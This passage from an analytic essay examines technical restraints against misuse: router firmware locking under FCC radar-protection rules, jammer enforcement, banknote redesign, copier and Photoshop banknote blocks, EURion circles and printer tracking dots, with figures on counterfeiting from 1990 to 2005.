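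By then some manufacturers had reason to lock everything. Refusing all outside firmware takes less engineering than protecting only the radio's limits and leaving the rest of the router open. If one buyer in 200 wants independent firmware, a maker that locks everyone out loses at most 0.5% of its sales, but one that locks too little could lose the right to sell the model. Over-compliance is therefore sensible for the company, though a minority of customers lose out. Some manufacturers did the extra engineering. In 2016 Linksys said it would keep the radio settings separate on one of its product lines so owners could keep installing open-source firmware.

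TP-Link, a large Chinese router maker, agreed in August 2016 to pay a $200,000 fine in a settlement with the FCC. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, several of its models had a user setting that let them exceed their approved power on certain channels. TP-Link (2016) said that the routers met the limits when it shipped them, but that customers could have exceeded them unintentionally.

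This violation involved TP-Link's own firmware and the older 2.4-gigahertz band. Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers* reports that the company had also blocked third-party firmware on its routers to comply with the new 5-gigahertz rules. The settlement required TP-Link to work with open-source developers and chip makers on a way for customers to install such firmware without exceeding the radio limits.

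The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, welcomed the agreement because it helped to undo an unintended effect of the FCC's policy. The agreement bound only one company, which promised to work on a solution but not to deliver one. Other makers could still block outside firmware, and nobody seems to have measured how many did.

It is also hard to tell whether the 2014 rule reduced interference with radar, because the FCC was fining operators at the same time and equipment makers were improving how their products detected radar. The fines of 2020 show that interference continued after the rule, but without a count of incidents per radar, it is unclear whether it became less frequent.

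### Europe's unused power

The European Union included a similar idea in its Radio Equipment Directive of 2014. Article 3(3)(i) requires radio equipment to support features that allow software to be loaded only if the combination of equipment and software has been shown to comply. The clause has no effect until the European Commission names the types of equipment it covers. The Commission began studying whether to do so but appears not to have named any by 2026.

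Free software groups oppose the clause because it would require a demonstration of compliance for each combination of device and software. A volunteer project such as OpenWrt publishes firmware for well over a thousand models. If each test cost 2,000 euros, testing 1,000 models would cost 2 million euros, and a new release might require repeating the tests. A router manufacturer would have to test only its own models.

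The Commission has activated other parts of the same article, which since August 2025 have required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and privacy and guard against fraud. These requirements do not forbid independent firmware, but a manufacturer could meet them most easily by accepting only its own updates. Europe may therefore get some of the locking that article 3(3)(i) would bring, even if the Commission never activates that provision.

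### Jammers

Regulators face no such conflict over jammers, because private owners have almost no lawful use for them. American law forbids anyone, including local police, to make, import, sell or operate one, with exceptions mainly for the federal government.

A jammer needs little power, particularly against satellite navigation. GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and a receiver on the ground picks up roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. In open space, the signal from a hundredth-of-a-watt jammer a kilometre away would be about 20,000 times as strong at the receiver. Buildings and hills weaken the jamming signal a great deal, but a cheap device in a vehicle can still disrupt receivers well beyond the vehicle.

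Many people who use jammers do not mean to disrupt anyone else, but they can still put aviation systems at risk. In late 2009 engineers testing a GPS landing aid at Newark airport in New Jersey noticed that its receivers briefly lost the signal every day. Investigators took about two months to trace the problem to a lorry driver with a cheap jammer who passed on the motorway beside the airport. In 2012 a jammer in a pickup truck interfered with the same system. The driver wanted to stop his employer tracking the truck, and the FCC proposed fining him $31,875. Engineers also moved some of the landing aid's antennas further from the road.

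Roadside studies suggest that such drivers are fairly common. Sentinel, a British research project, placed about 20 monitors beside roads and reported in 2012 that one had recorded more than 60 jamming incidents in six months. STRIKE3, a European project, ran monitors at about 50 sites in more than 20 countries between 2016 and 2019. It detected roughly half a million signals that could affect satellite navigation and classed about 59,000, or 12%, as deliberate jamming. The rest were mostly accidental emissions from other equipment.

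Both projects counted events, not devices, so the number of users is hard to estimate. One driver passing the British monitor with a jammer every other working day could account for all 60 incidents, since six months contain about 130 working days. The researchers also chose the sites, often near airports or busy roads, so the counts cannot show how common jammers are nationally. They are good evidence that the sales bans had not removed jammers from the roads, but nobody can say how many more there would have been without the bans.

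A jammer transmits, so it is easier to trace than a scanner, but it is still hard to find because it is usually moving and on the air only briefly in any one place. Jason Humphreys, a Florida commuter, ran a phone jammer in his car for up to two years to stop other drivers talking on their phones. The FCC found him only after a phone company noticed that its masts along one road failed at the same times each day. Sheriff's deputies lost radio contact as they approached his car. The FCC fined him $48,000.

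Sellers are harder to reach, because many are abroad and post single devices directly to buyers. Equipment authorisation doesn't stop them, because jammer makers never apply for it. In 2014 the FCC proposed a fine of $34.9 million against C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese online retailer that had advertised 285 models to Americans and sold ten jammers to undercover FCC staff. The FCC confirmed the fine in 2016, but it has few ways to collect from a company with no assets in the United States.

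Customs officers can stop a jammer at the border only if they open the parcel it is in. In the year to September 2024, about 1.4 billion low-value parcels entered the United States, nearly four million a day. The Department of Homeland Security said in June 2025 that seizures of jammers had risen by 830% since 2021. Some of that rise may reflect more searching, and seizure counts don't show how many jammers got through. The department was also concerned about burglars who use jammers to disable wireless alarms and cameras, and a small fine is unlikely to deter them.

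In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, to possess a device such as a signal jammer where there is reason to suspect that somebody will use it to steal a vehicle. This would let the police act when they find a jammer in a car, without having to catch anyone using it. The power is easier to justify for jammers than for scanners or routers, which millions of people own for lawful reasons.

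## Colour copiers and banknote design, 1985 to 2003

Unlike jammers, colour copiers have many lawful uses, so banning them was hardly an option when they became good enough to reproduce a banknote. Banknote issuers, mostly central banks and finance ministries, made their notes harder to copy. Manufacturers built copiers that would not copy money. They also built many that printed a hidden code on every page.

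### Why copiers alarmed the issuers

Until the 1980s, making a convincing counterfeit banknote took skill and special equipment. The United States prints its notes by intaglio, in which a press forces the paper into inked grooves, leaving raised lines that people can feel. Most counterfeiters used lithographic presses, which print from flat plates, and had to make many notes to recover their costs. These large runs helped the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, trace them.

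Colour copiers removed the need for skill in counterfeiting. Around 1980, Secret Service agents asked a researcher in San Jose, California, whether she could duplicate a $50 note, and she did it in 20 minutes, according to The Virginian-Pilot. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Treasury Seeks Means to Make Counterfeit Cash Easier to Detect* describes two Kansas teenagers who made $15,000 in $20 notes on a father's copier. Their shopping spree ended when they tried to pass one of the notes at a garage sale.

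Few people had a colour copier at first. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), only two companies sold them in 1985, at more than $40,000 a machine. Twenty-one companies made colour copiers or printers by 1992, and in 1993 an inkjet colour copier cost about $9,000 to $10,000.

The council put the value of fakes made on office copiers at $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The Virginian-Pilot reported roughly $30 million for 1994, but that figure included fakes made with computers, so it may not be directly comparable with the council's. The council's committee calculated that the total would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion in 2000 if it kept doubling every year, though it expected the government to act long before then.

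Counterfeiting was still a small problem when the committee wrote. For every $1 million that the US Federal Reserve handled in 1991, people in the United States passed about $60 in fakes, and about 90% of counterfeits came from lithographic presses. The committee still thought casual counterfeiters were the greatest threat, because they would be numerous, widely scattered and almost impossible to trace.

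The committee's figures on inkjet printers only partly support this. In the nine months to June 1993, the Secret Service recorded 205 cases of inkjet fakes, with a total face value of about $66,000. Of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, 41 involved only one or two notes. But the eight largest cases produced 868 of the 1,524 fake $20 notes, or 57%. A restraint that stopped the other 107 cases would have kept out less than half of these fakes.

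Counterfeiting could also cost issuers more than the face value of the fakes. Murphy, Dubbel and Benson, in *The Securities Technology Institute for Counterfeit Deterrence*, estimated that about 65% of American paper money circulated abroad. Foreigners who hold these notes are in effect lending to the US Treasury without interest, a benefit the article valued at $14 billion a year. The Treasury would lose some of that benefit if foreigners lost confidence in the notes.

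### What the committee advised

The committee recommended several new features for each note because it thought no single feature would stop even casual counterfeiters. It also wanted the Treasury to encourage banknote-detecting sensors in colour copiers and printers, and to consider requiring the machines to mark their output with a serial number.

The National Research Council expected skilled people to get round the banknote sensors, and warned that adding the necessary electronics might make cheap printers much more expensive. Many copiers, scanners and printers had no such sensor.

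The National Research Council reported that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American notes, normally needed two to five years to introduce a new note feature. The Treasury announced its redesign in 1994. Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen called the redesign "a pre-emptive step" and denied that any crisis had prompted it (*dollar revamped to foil hi tech crooks*, The Moscow Times). The new $100 note appeared in 1996, and new $50, $20, $10 and $5 notes followed by 2000.

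### Notes that a copier cannot reproduce

A copier shines a light on a document, records the light reflected at one fixed angle, and stores the result as a grid of dots. The features of the 1996 notes depend on what this process misses.

A watermark is a picture papermakers make by varying the density of the paper. It appears when somebody holds the note up to a light, because the thinner parts let more light through. A copier records reflected light, so the watermark leaves almost no trace on the copy. American notes had carried watermarks from 1869 to 1879, and the designers of the 1996 note moved the portrait off centre to make room for a new watermark.

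The security thread is a polyester strip inside the paper, less than two millimetres wide and printed with the note's value. It too is visible only against a light. The U.S. Secret Service's *Design Features for Series 1990-1995 Issued Currency* attributes the thread's introduction to improvements in colour copiers. The thread in the 1996 note also glows red under ultraviolet light.

Colour-shifting ink, which changes colour as the note tilts, contains tiny flakes. The National Research Council describes a typical flake as having an aluminium core, a transparent layer about 400 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and a very thin outer film of metal. Some light reflects from the film, and some crosses the transparent layer, reflects from the core and crosses back. The two reflections reinforce each other when the extra distance travelled by the light from the core is a whole number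 of wavelengths.

That distance is 2 × n × d × cos θ, where d is the thickness of the layer, θ is the angle at which light crosses it, and n is its refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light (about 1.38 for magnesium fluoride, a common choice). For a 400-nanometre layer seen from straight above, the distance is 2 × 1.38 × 400, or about 1,100 nanometres, which fits two wavelengths of green light at 550 nanometres each. If the viewer tilts the note by 45 degrees, light crosses the layer at about 31 degrees and the distance falls to about 950 nanometres. The favoured wavelength is then about 475 nanometres, which is blue.

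Manufacturers can add pigments to get other pairs of colours. The ink on the 1996 note changes from green to black. A copier records only one of the two colours and prints it in ordinary toner, which looks the same colour from every angle.

Microprinting is lettering so small that it looks like a thin line. On notes of the early 1990s, the line was 6 to 7 thousandths of an inch high. A copier that records 400 dots per inch fits fewer than three dots into that height, but a capital E needs at least five, for its three bars and the two gaps between them. At 600 dots per inch there are about four, and at 1,200 about eight, which is enough. The committee therefore expected microprinting to work only for a while.

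The 1996 note also has fine concentric lines behind the portrait. If lines repeat 210 times an inch and a scanner takes 200 samples an inch, the scan shows a false ripple that repeats ten times an inch, the difference between the two rates. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) notes that such patterns are ineffective against modern high-resolution equipment.

All these features work only if somebody checks the note. The committee heard that people accepted even very poor fakes in broad daylight. Anyone who spots a fake must hand it to the authorities without compensation, so shopkeepers have a financial reason not to check notes they have already accepted. The Treasury also let old notes remain valid, so a copy of an older design did not need the new features. Determined counterfeiters could also imitate some features, and one passed a note with a simulated thread 18 months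 after the real thread appeared.

The issuer bore almost all of the cost, which was modest. An American note cost about 3.5 cents to make in the mid-1990s. Colour-shifting ink cost roughly a hundred times as much as ordinary intaglio ink, but each note needed only a small patch of it.

### Copiers that recognise banknotes

By 1993 Canon had installed a banknote detector in its latest colour copiers. According to Canon's patent, the machine scanned the page several times to find the note, work out its exact position and angle, and check for a seal where one should be. If it found the seal, it printed a black image. Owners could also choose a machine that shut down until a repairman reset it.

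The detector could reportedly store only 32 images, four notes from each of eight currencies. It might therefore miss many of the world's notes, and any design issued after the copier left the factory. The committee did not know how well the system worked, partly because the law prevented members from testing it. It also warned that buyers would reject an expensive copier that would not copy lawful material resembling money.

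The committee suggested that many countries put the same mark on their notes, one that a copier could find easily at any size or angle. Omron, a Japanese electronics company, was working on a similar idea. Its patent, *Image processing device for identifying an input image, and copier including same* (2002), goes back to a Japanese filing of January 1994. The inventors wanted a device that raised very few false alarms and could handle newly issued documents.

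Issuers began putting a pattern of five small circles on their notes around 1996. Germany used it on three denominations of the mark, and the Bank of England later disguised the circles as the heads of musical notes on a £20 note honouring the composer Edward Elgar. On the American $20 note of 2003, the circles are the zeros in small yellow 20s scattered across the background. China, India and some other countries use a different arrangement of five circles.

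The central banks did not announce the pattern. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, found it in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation, after the constellation Orion and EUR, the code for the euro.

In a single slide, *The EURion Constellation*, Kuhn (2002) explains how a copier can find the pattern. Each circle is about a millimetre across and usually yellow. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the circles stand out in the part of the scan that records blue, although people barely notice them. The machine searches for spots of the right size and shape, then checks whether five of them form the right arrangement.

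The circles alone stopped the copier that researchers tested, according to *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), a web page by Murdoch. A mailing-list post from the same year, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reports that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made the machine signal that it had found currency. The mark therefore triggers the block whether or not the sheet is a banknote. Later detection in image-editing software works differently.

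This means that others can print the mark on their own documents. In December 2025 people affected by a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, an American health insurer, received settlement cheques that carried several EURion constellations. A colour copier may not reproduce such a cheque, even for someone's own records.

### A target designed to be recognised

The block is practical because issuers control the design of their notes and can print a shared mark on them. A copier then has to detect only one pattern, and a machine made in 1998 can recognise a note designed in 2008. Without the mark, it would need stored descriptions of every banknote, which would go out of date whenever a country changed a design.

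Designers can also choose a mark that is rare in ordinary documents. Suppose a lawful A4 page has 100 yellow circles scattered at random. If two of them are the right distance apart, they determine where the mark's other three circles must be. The chance that any of the 100 lies within half a millimetre of a given spot is about one in 800, so the chance that circles fill all three spots is about one in 500 million. If the right distance is 10 millimetres, the page will have about ten suitable pairs, so roughly one such page in 50 million would cause a false alarm. The true rate would be higher because real pages contain regular patterns, such as dotted wrapping paper, but a designer can choose an irregular arrangement that few patterns share.

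Few other kinds of misuse share three features of banknote counterfeiting. A small number of institutions design all the notes, they can replace old notes over time, and hardly anyone has a lawful need for a full-size colour copy of one.

The two approaches make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

| | Redesigned note | Block in the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The issuer | Copier makers, with a mark that the issuer supplies |
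| What a casual counterfeiter gets | A copy that looks wrong to anyone who checks | No usable copy |
| Counterfeiters with printing presses | Must imitate each feature | Are unaffected |
| Main weaknesses | People who do not check, and old notes that remain valid | Old copiers, and notes without the mark |
| Burden on lawful copier owners | None | An occasional refusal |

A block is particularly useful where people don't look closely at their money, because it works whether or not they check. The two measures arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate in counterfeiting statistics.

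### Tracking dots

Many colour laser printers and copiers also print a code in tiny yellow dots on every page. Xerox pioneered the method in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would use its copiers to counterfeit money, and Canon developed a similar one. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across and a millimetre apart, so few people notice them on white paper. They typically record the machine's serial number and often the date and time of printing. The pattern may repeat about 150 times on an A4 page, so a fragment of the page is often enough to read the code.

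*Secret Forensic Codes in Color Laser Printers*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the version of the code used in Xerox's DocuColor machines. Each block of dots is a grid of 15 by 8 positions. Of these 120 positions, 98 hold up to 14 numbers of seven binary digits each, where a dot means one and a gap means zero. The other 22 are check positions, which help detect a dot that failed to print. About four of the 14 numbers were usually unused.

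The practice was not entirely secret. The committee explained in its 1993 report that some advanced copiers hid their serial number on everything they copied. In a footnote, it acknowledged that this would raise "other public policy issues", but left these aside because it was considering only counterfeiting. Few copier owners would have read the report, however, and most manufacturers did not mention the code in their manuals.

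The codes gained wider public attention in October 2004, when news broke that Dutch investigators were using them to trace counterfeiters who had printed on a Canon colour laser printer. PC World magazine reported a month later that printers had carried such codes for many years. In 2005 EFF asked the public to send in test pages and worked out how to read the DocuColor pattern.

EFF later obtained government documents that it said suggested all the major makers of colour laser printers had secretly agreed with governments to make their output traceable, but this remains an inference. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks, denied developing the codes, though Xerox said in a product description that it had installed its system to meet the requirements of numerous governments.

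In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden analysed pages from 106 printer models by 18 manufacturers and found four coding schemes. They also published software that can read the codes or mask them, partly to protect whistleblowers. By then EFF had concluded that people should assume all recent colour laser printers leave some kind of tracking information.

### The leak of 2017

The best-known case involving the dots is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. In June 2017 the news website The Intercept published a secret NSA report she had leaked. Outside experts found yellow dots in the published copy and read a serial number and printing date from them. Many commentators concluded that the dots had given her away.

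The public record does not establish that the dots led the FBI to Winner. The FBI arrested her two days before The Intercept published the report, so the experts' reading of the dots cannot have led to her. The Intercept had earlier shown the government a copy to check that it was genuine, and investigators could have read the dots on that copy. But the FBI gave another explanation in its sworn statement. The copy had creases, which suggested that somebody had printed it and carried it out. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer.

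The dots could have confirmed the audit's finding, and they might matter more where an employer keeps no record of who prints what. A person who posts an anonymous leaflet or sends a document to a journalist could reveal which machine produced it without knowing that the machine had marked the page.

### Is the tracking justified?

The argument for the dots is that they address the problem that worried the committee most, the casual counterfeiter who makes a few notes and otherwise leaves no trail. The serial number in the dots can link those notes to a machine, and can show that fakes found in different cities came from the same one. Unlike a block, the dots do not prevent copying, and the manufacturer does not need to receive a copy of what its customers print. An investigator needs the page itself and a way to connect the serial number to an owner.

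People have also used the dots to detect other kinds of fraud. In early 2025 collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as mid-1990s prototypes and found that the dots on many of them encoded a 2024 printing date.

The objection is that the dots mark everybody's pages to catch very few people. The committee expected Americans to make about 2 billion colour copies in 1994. If all $30 million of that year's copier and computer fakes had been $20 notes, each on its own sheet, they would have filled 1.5 million sheets, or about one for every 1,300 colour copies. If every copier added a code, everyone else's pages would carry one too. The code also stays on the page for as long as the paper lasts, and a government looking for a critic can read it as easily as one looking for a counterfeiter.

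Secrecy weakened the case further. The National Research Council thought a serial number would be an excellent deterrent "once the public became aware of this capability". The dots could not deter casual counterfeiters who had never heard of them, so for nearly two decades the codes could do little more than help investigators after the fact. Secrecy may have helped catch some people who would otherwise have taken precautions, but it also denied lawful owners the chance to object or choose another machine.

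The dots also miss much of the casual counterfeiting they might have deterred. The committee predicted that inkjet printers would become the casual counterfeiter's main tool and suggested extending the codes to them, but the known yellow-dot systems are on laser machines. A less intrusive rule would have marked only pages that the machine flagged as possible banknotes. This would have left nearly all lawful printing unmarked, but counterfeits that the detector missed would have carried no code, and those are the ones for which investigators would most need it.

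## Banknote detection in home scanners, printers and software, 2000 to 2007

Blocking banknote copying on photocopiers does not stop a person from using a home computer, a scanner and an inkjet printer instead. By 2000 many households owned all three, and the central banks set out to block banknote copying on those as well.

### The central banks' system

The central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. By late 1998 they had apparently paid for a first phase of work by Digimarc, an Oregon company that makes digital watermarks. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a full system against counterfeiting with personal computers. They announced it in March 2004 in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*,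 a statement from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks.

The Counterfeit Deterrence System prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing images of protected banknotes. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, then made up of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities, supplied it to manufacturers. The announcement of the system did not mention Digimarc. Digimarc's contract, the *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*, became public with the other party's name blacked out.

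A digital watermark is a pattern spread across a whole picture and too faint for people to notice. In a simple version, the designer makes thousands of tiny areas slightly lighter or darker, following a secret list. The detector adds up the brightness of the areas that should be lighter and subtracts that of the areas that should be darker. The result is close to zero for an ordinary picture but larger for a marked one, because the small changes accumulate.

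A marked picture's total grows in proportion to the number of areas, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the designer shifts each area by a twentieth of the picture's normal variation. With 2,500 areas, the total from a marked picture would be 2.5 times the typical random result, and about one ordinary picture in 160 would reach that total by chance. With 10,000 areas, it would be five times the typical random result, and about one ordinary picture in 3.5 million would reach it. Digimarc has kept its method secret, so the real system may differ a good deal.

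Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. The central banks said makers did so because they recognised the harm counterfeit money could do to their customers and the public, but other reasons probably mattered more. The group gave the software away, so adding it cost little, and central bankers openly kept legislation as an option. A company that refused also risked a reputation for helping criminals.

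Making a fake banknote at home usually involves scanning, editing and printing, and a block at any stage can stop a casual user. If 30% of the scanners, 30% of the editing programs and 30% of the printers in use had the block, and households mixed old and new equipment at random, about 66% of homes would have at least one blocked stage. The true share would be lower, because people who replace one device often replace the others together with it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the products that contained the system.

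The system is still in use. Digimarc (2022) announced that its agreement with the group, which by then had 35 central banks, would run to the end of 2029. The European Central Bank (ECB) described the blocks as a current defence in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025).

### Adobe's admission

The public learned of the system two months before the central banks announced it. Users of Photoshop CS, the new version of Adobe's professional image editor, found that it would not open scans of banknotes and showed a warning about counterfeiting. On 10 January 2004 Adobe acknowledged adding the block, which was apparently the first in a consumer software product, according to MIT Technology Review's *Adobe Booby Traps Photoshop to Thwart Counterfeiters*. Jasc had also added the block to Paint Shop Pro, a cheaper editor.

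Users complained on Adobe's forums that the company had added a banknote block to a $649 program without telling them. Pallatto (2004), in *Adobe Anti-Counterfeiting*, a column for the trade magazine eWEEK, was troubled more by Adobe's failure to disclose the block than by the block itself. Adobe said it had kept quiet to avoid helping counterfeiters get around it. Pallatto replied that announcing a block does not explain how to defeat it, and that users had quickly found this one anyway.

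Pallatto also pointed out that advertisers and magazines often use pictures of money without intending to counterfeit it. American law allows many of these pictures, including one-sided colour prints that are less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note. Photoshop cannot determine the final print size when someone opens a scan, so it also blocks pictures that would be lawful.

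The central banks promised lawful users a way round this problem. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group runs a website that explains each country's rules on reproducing notes and directs people to official images where available. An illustrator who could previously scan a note lawfully now had to ask an authority for a picture and accept its conditions. This was a small nuisance for most illustrators but a bigger one for a satirist who wanted to mock the central bank.

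The March announcement said consumers would "not notice any difference" in the performance of products with the system, but Photoshop users had already noticed one. The statement is more accurate for the great majority of people, who never handle pictures of money.

### Secret code in general software

Photoshop is a general-purpose tool, and neither its users nor Adobe could inspect the part that determined what users were allowed to edit. The companies told reporters that they received neither the source code nor a description of the detection method.

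Pallatto worried about the precedent. If governments could persuade one company to hide a block in its product, they might ask others to block other illegal activities, and a developer could go further and write code that secretly reported suspects to the police. The central banks said that their system could not track how people used a computer. That appears to be right, and it makes the block less intrusive than the tracking dots on laser printouts. Secret reporting would also risk discovery, since researchers can monitor what a program sends over the internet. But Adobe's customers had to take the central banks' word or rely on outsiders willing to reverse-engineer the program.

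Open-source programs could not easily include the system. The best-known open-source image editor was GIMP, a free alternative to Photoshop written by volunteers. Its licence requires anyone who distributes the program to provide its source code, so the volunteers could not simply build in a secret component. If the central banks had published the component's code, any user could have removed it from the program.

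The American journalist Declan McCullagh made a similar argument about a compulsory block, according to EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004). He thought European officials were assuming that users could not alter their own software and that its supplier was subject to European law. Neither is usually true of open-source software. A block in Photoshop can still stop a casual counterfeiter, who may use whatever program is already on the computer, but a block on commercial editors leaves a free and lawful substitute available.

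### Murdoch's tests

Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge University, tested the new software in 2004 by automatically generating many altered pictures and recording which ones it refused. He found that the EURion constellation, the five small circles that stop colour copiers, was neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal. People had assumed that the software looked for these circles, and EDRi described it that way. The software accepted part of a £10 note that contained every known set of circles. It refused a slightly larger part, and still refused it after Murdoch blanked out the circles. It also refused part of a $20 note that had none.

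Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro switched between accepting and blocking images at the same points, so they were almost certainly running the same detector. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock market symbol, in the code, and news reports later confirmed that the company had written it. A square covering about 1.5% of the image of a £20 note could be enough to trigger the block, as one would expect if a mark were repeated across the whole design.

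The program checked most pictures quickly but took a few seconds longer on borderline ones. *Software Detection of Currency* suggests that the program may run a fast test first and continue to slower, more accurate ones only when the result is in doubt. This would spare lawful users a wait each time they opened an ordinary picture.

Murdoch could not produce a false alarm, and concluded that the designers had preferred to miss some banknotes rather than refuse innocent pictures. Adobe had rejected earlier versions from the central banks because they raised too many false alarms. If a million people each open 1,000 pictures a year, a detector that is wrong once in 100,000 pictures refuses 10,000 lawful ones, while one that is wrong once in 3.5 million refuses fewer than 300. Because Adobe could reject the detector, the voluntary arrangement gave lawful users some protection that a legal duty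 might have removed.

Keeping false alarms so rare meant that the detector missed some altered notes. Murdoch also expected that a skilled person could disable it.

### A compulsory block in Europe

European Voice (2004), a Brussels newspaper, reported in May that the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had considered a law at the ECB's request and put it "on ice". A spokeswoman said that legislation was further away than a year before because OLAF wanted to see whether voluntary agreements worked. An ECB expert warned that the bank and the European Commission could still propose a law if talks with industry failed.

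In June that year, however, *The Observer* reported that the EU would force manufacturers to install the block and would draft the law by the end of the year. In August the ECB's *Euro banknotes* (2004) announced a public consultation on making the system mandatory for manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software. The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery* also covered the plan. These accounts are compatible if the ECB was still pressing for a law that the officials responsible for drafting it did not want.

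No such law seems to have followed. The ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) named security features, public education and good police work as the three main defences against counterfeits. It also reported that the number of fakes withdrawn from circulation had been steady at just under 50,000 a month since October 2003. The bank therefore had a weaker case for compulsion than when the number was rising.

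A legal requirement would also have been difficult to apply. The ECB told European Voice that a law would target products "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems". It added that this meant products used for counterfeiting, but people use the same scanners for family photographs. Read broadly, the definition would have covered phones with cameras, and probably operating systems. Every small developer of image software would have needed the central banks' secret code, and volunteers who gave their programs away might have had to stop distributing them in Europe.

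The United States appears never to have formally proposed a federal mandate. Pallatto thought voluntary measures much better than one, and American officials worked with manufacturers instead. In 2006 the National Research Council considered blocks in all digital tools an obvious future goal, but did not propose a law to achieve it.

### Who made the fakes in 2005

The best evidence on home counterfeiting from these years is in the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), which used Secret Service figures for the year to September 2005. The figures separate notes that somebody accepted (passed counterfeits) from those the authorities seized before anyone used them. The table gives the face value of both in the United States, in millions of dollars.

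| Method | Usual maker | Passed | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printer | Hobbyist or petty criminal | 29.2 | 5.9 |
| Laser printer or copier | Hobbyist or petty criminal | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Offset press in the US | Professional | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Offset press abroad | Professional | 21.2 | 1.3 |
| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Total | | 56.2 | 14.7 |

Counterfeits made on inkjet printers and laser machines accounted for 54% of the total value passed and seized. The council compared this with 1995, when digital methods produced less than 1% of the counterfeits found in the country. It also reported a worldwide digital share of nearly 35% in 2005, though its table gives about 40%.

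The 1995 figure of under 1% is doubtful. If copier fakes were still worth $6 million that year, the low end of the 1992 estimate, the total would have had to exceed $600 million for them to make up less than 1% of it. That is more than eight times the 2005 level. The 1995 count probably left out colour copiers, which the 2005 count includes. The Treasury reported that digital methods accounted for fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations shut down in 1995 and 93% of those shut down in 2001. The increase was certainly large, but probably smaller than a rise from 1% to 54%.

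Seizure rates help to explain why the authorities wanted to block copying. Police seized 78% of the state-sponsored notes before anyone could pass them, but only 17% of the inkjet notes, because home counterfeiters print a few at a time and spend them at once. This leaves no stockpile to find, so the best opportunities to stop these notes are when somebody prints or tries to spend one.

### Five classes of counterfeiter

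The council sorted counterfeiters by skill and resources.

| Class | Typical person | Equipment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | An unusually motivated individual | Scissors, glue and artistic skill | Very small |
| Hobbyist | A young adult, median age about 18, usually working alone | Home or office scanner and printer | A few notes as needed |
| Petty criminal | Someone of any age with clear criminal intent | The same, plus special paper and inks | Small to moderate, often over years |
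| Professional | A trained printer, often in a criminal group | Offset presses and high-end printers | Large |
| State-sponsored | A member of a large organisation | The kinds of presses and paper that governments use | Large |

Hobbyists are close to pure casual misusers, while petty criminals have ordinary machines but are determined to get round obstacles. The council rated the Counterfeit Deterrence System as having high value against one class of counterfeiter and low value against one other. The high rating fits hobbyists best and the low one petty criminals, since primitive counterfeiters use no digital equipment and states copy the government's own printing methods. The council rated the watermark in the paper as having at least some value against all five classes.

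The report supports this reading. The council judged that blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but "are not proof against a determined hacker", and that a badly made block could seriously interfere with the equipment. The claim about casual counterfeiting is plausible, but the council offered no measurements for it. It conceded elsewhere that nobody can establish how effective any particular feature is without figures for how many notes each class of counterfeiter makes and passes.

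The block's potential effect depends on what share of the $31.3 million of digital notes passed in 2005 came from hobbyists rather than petty criminals, and the council did not estimate that share. If hobbyists made $10 million of the notes, a block that stopped all of them would have cut the value of all passed counterfeits by about 18%. If they made $20 million, it would have cut the value by about 36%. These are upper limits, since some hobbyists had older equipment and others could have used an unblocked program.

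The National Research Council's next report, *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), did not include the block in its list of features with significant value against digital counterfeiting. The committee may have doubted the block's value, or it may have limited the list to features that people and cash machines check.

Two cheaper measures might have reached many of the same people. The Secret Service won convictions against more than 90% of the counterfeiters it charged, and the council thought that publicizing this could deter hobbyists, who are young and often do not think through the consequences. Manufacturers told the council that even basic note-reading machines caught 90% of domestic counterfeits. Neither measure restricts scanners, though shops would have to buy the machines and use them.

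### Did copier blocks push amateurs to inkjets?

In 2005, the value of inkjet counterfeits passed in the United States was about 13 times that of counterfeits made on laser printers and copiers. Many colour copiers had blocks by then, and these may have pushed amateurs to inkjet printers, though the ratio alone does not establish this. If they did, the blocks displaced counterfeiting without reducing it much.

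Price and ownership explain the pattern at least as well. By 2006 a good inkjet printer cost less than $100, about a hundredth of the 1993 price of an inkjet colour copier, and a capable scanner cost a few hundred dollars or less. The National Research Council noted that inkjet printers dominated the home market. If would-be counterfeiters had access to 13 inkjet printers for every colour laser machine, and were equally likely to misuse either, the 2005 figures would be the same without any block.

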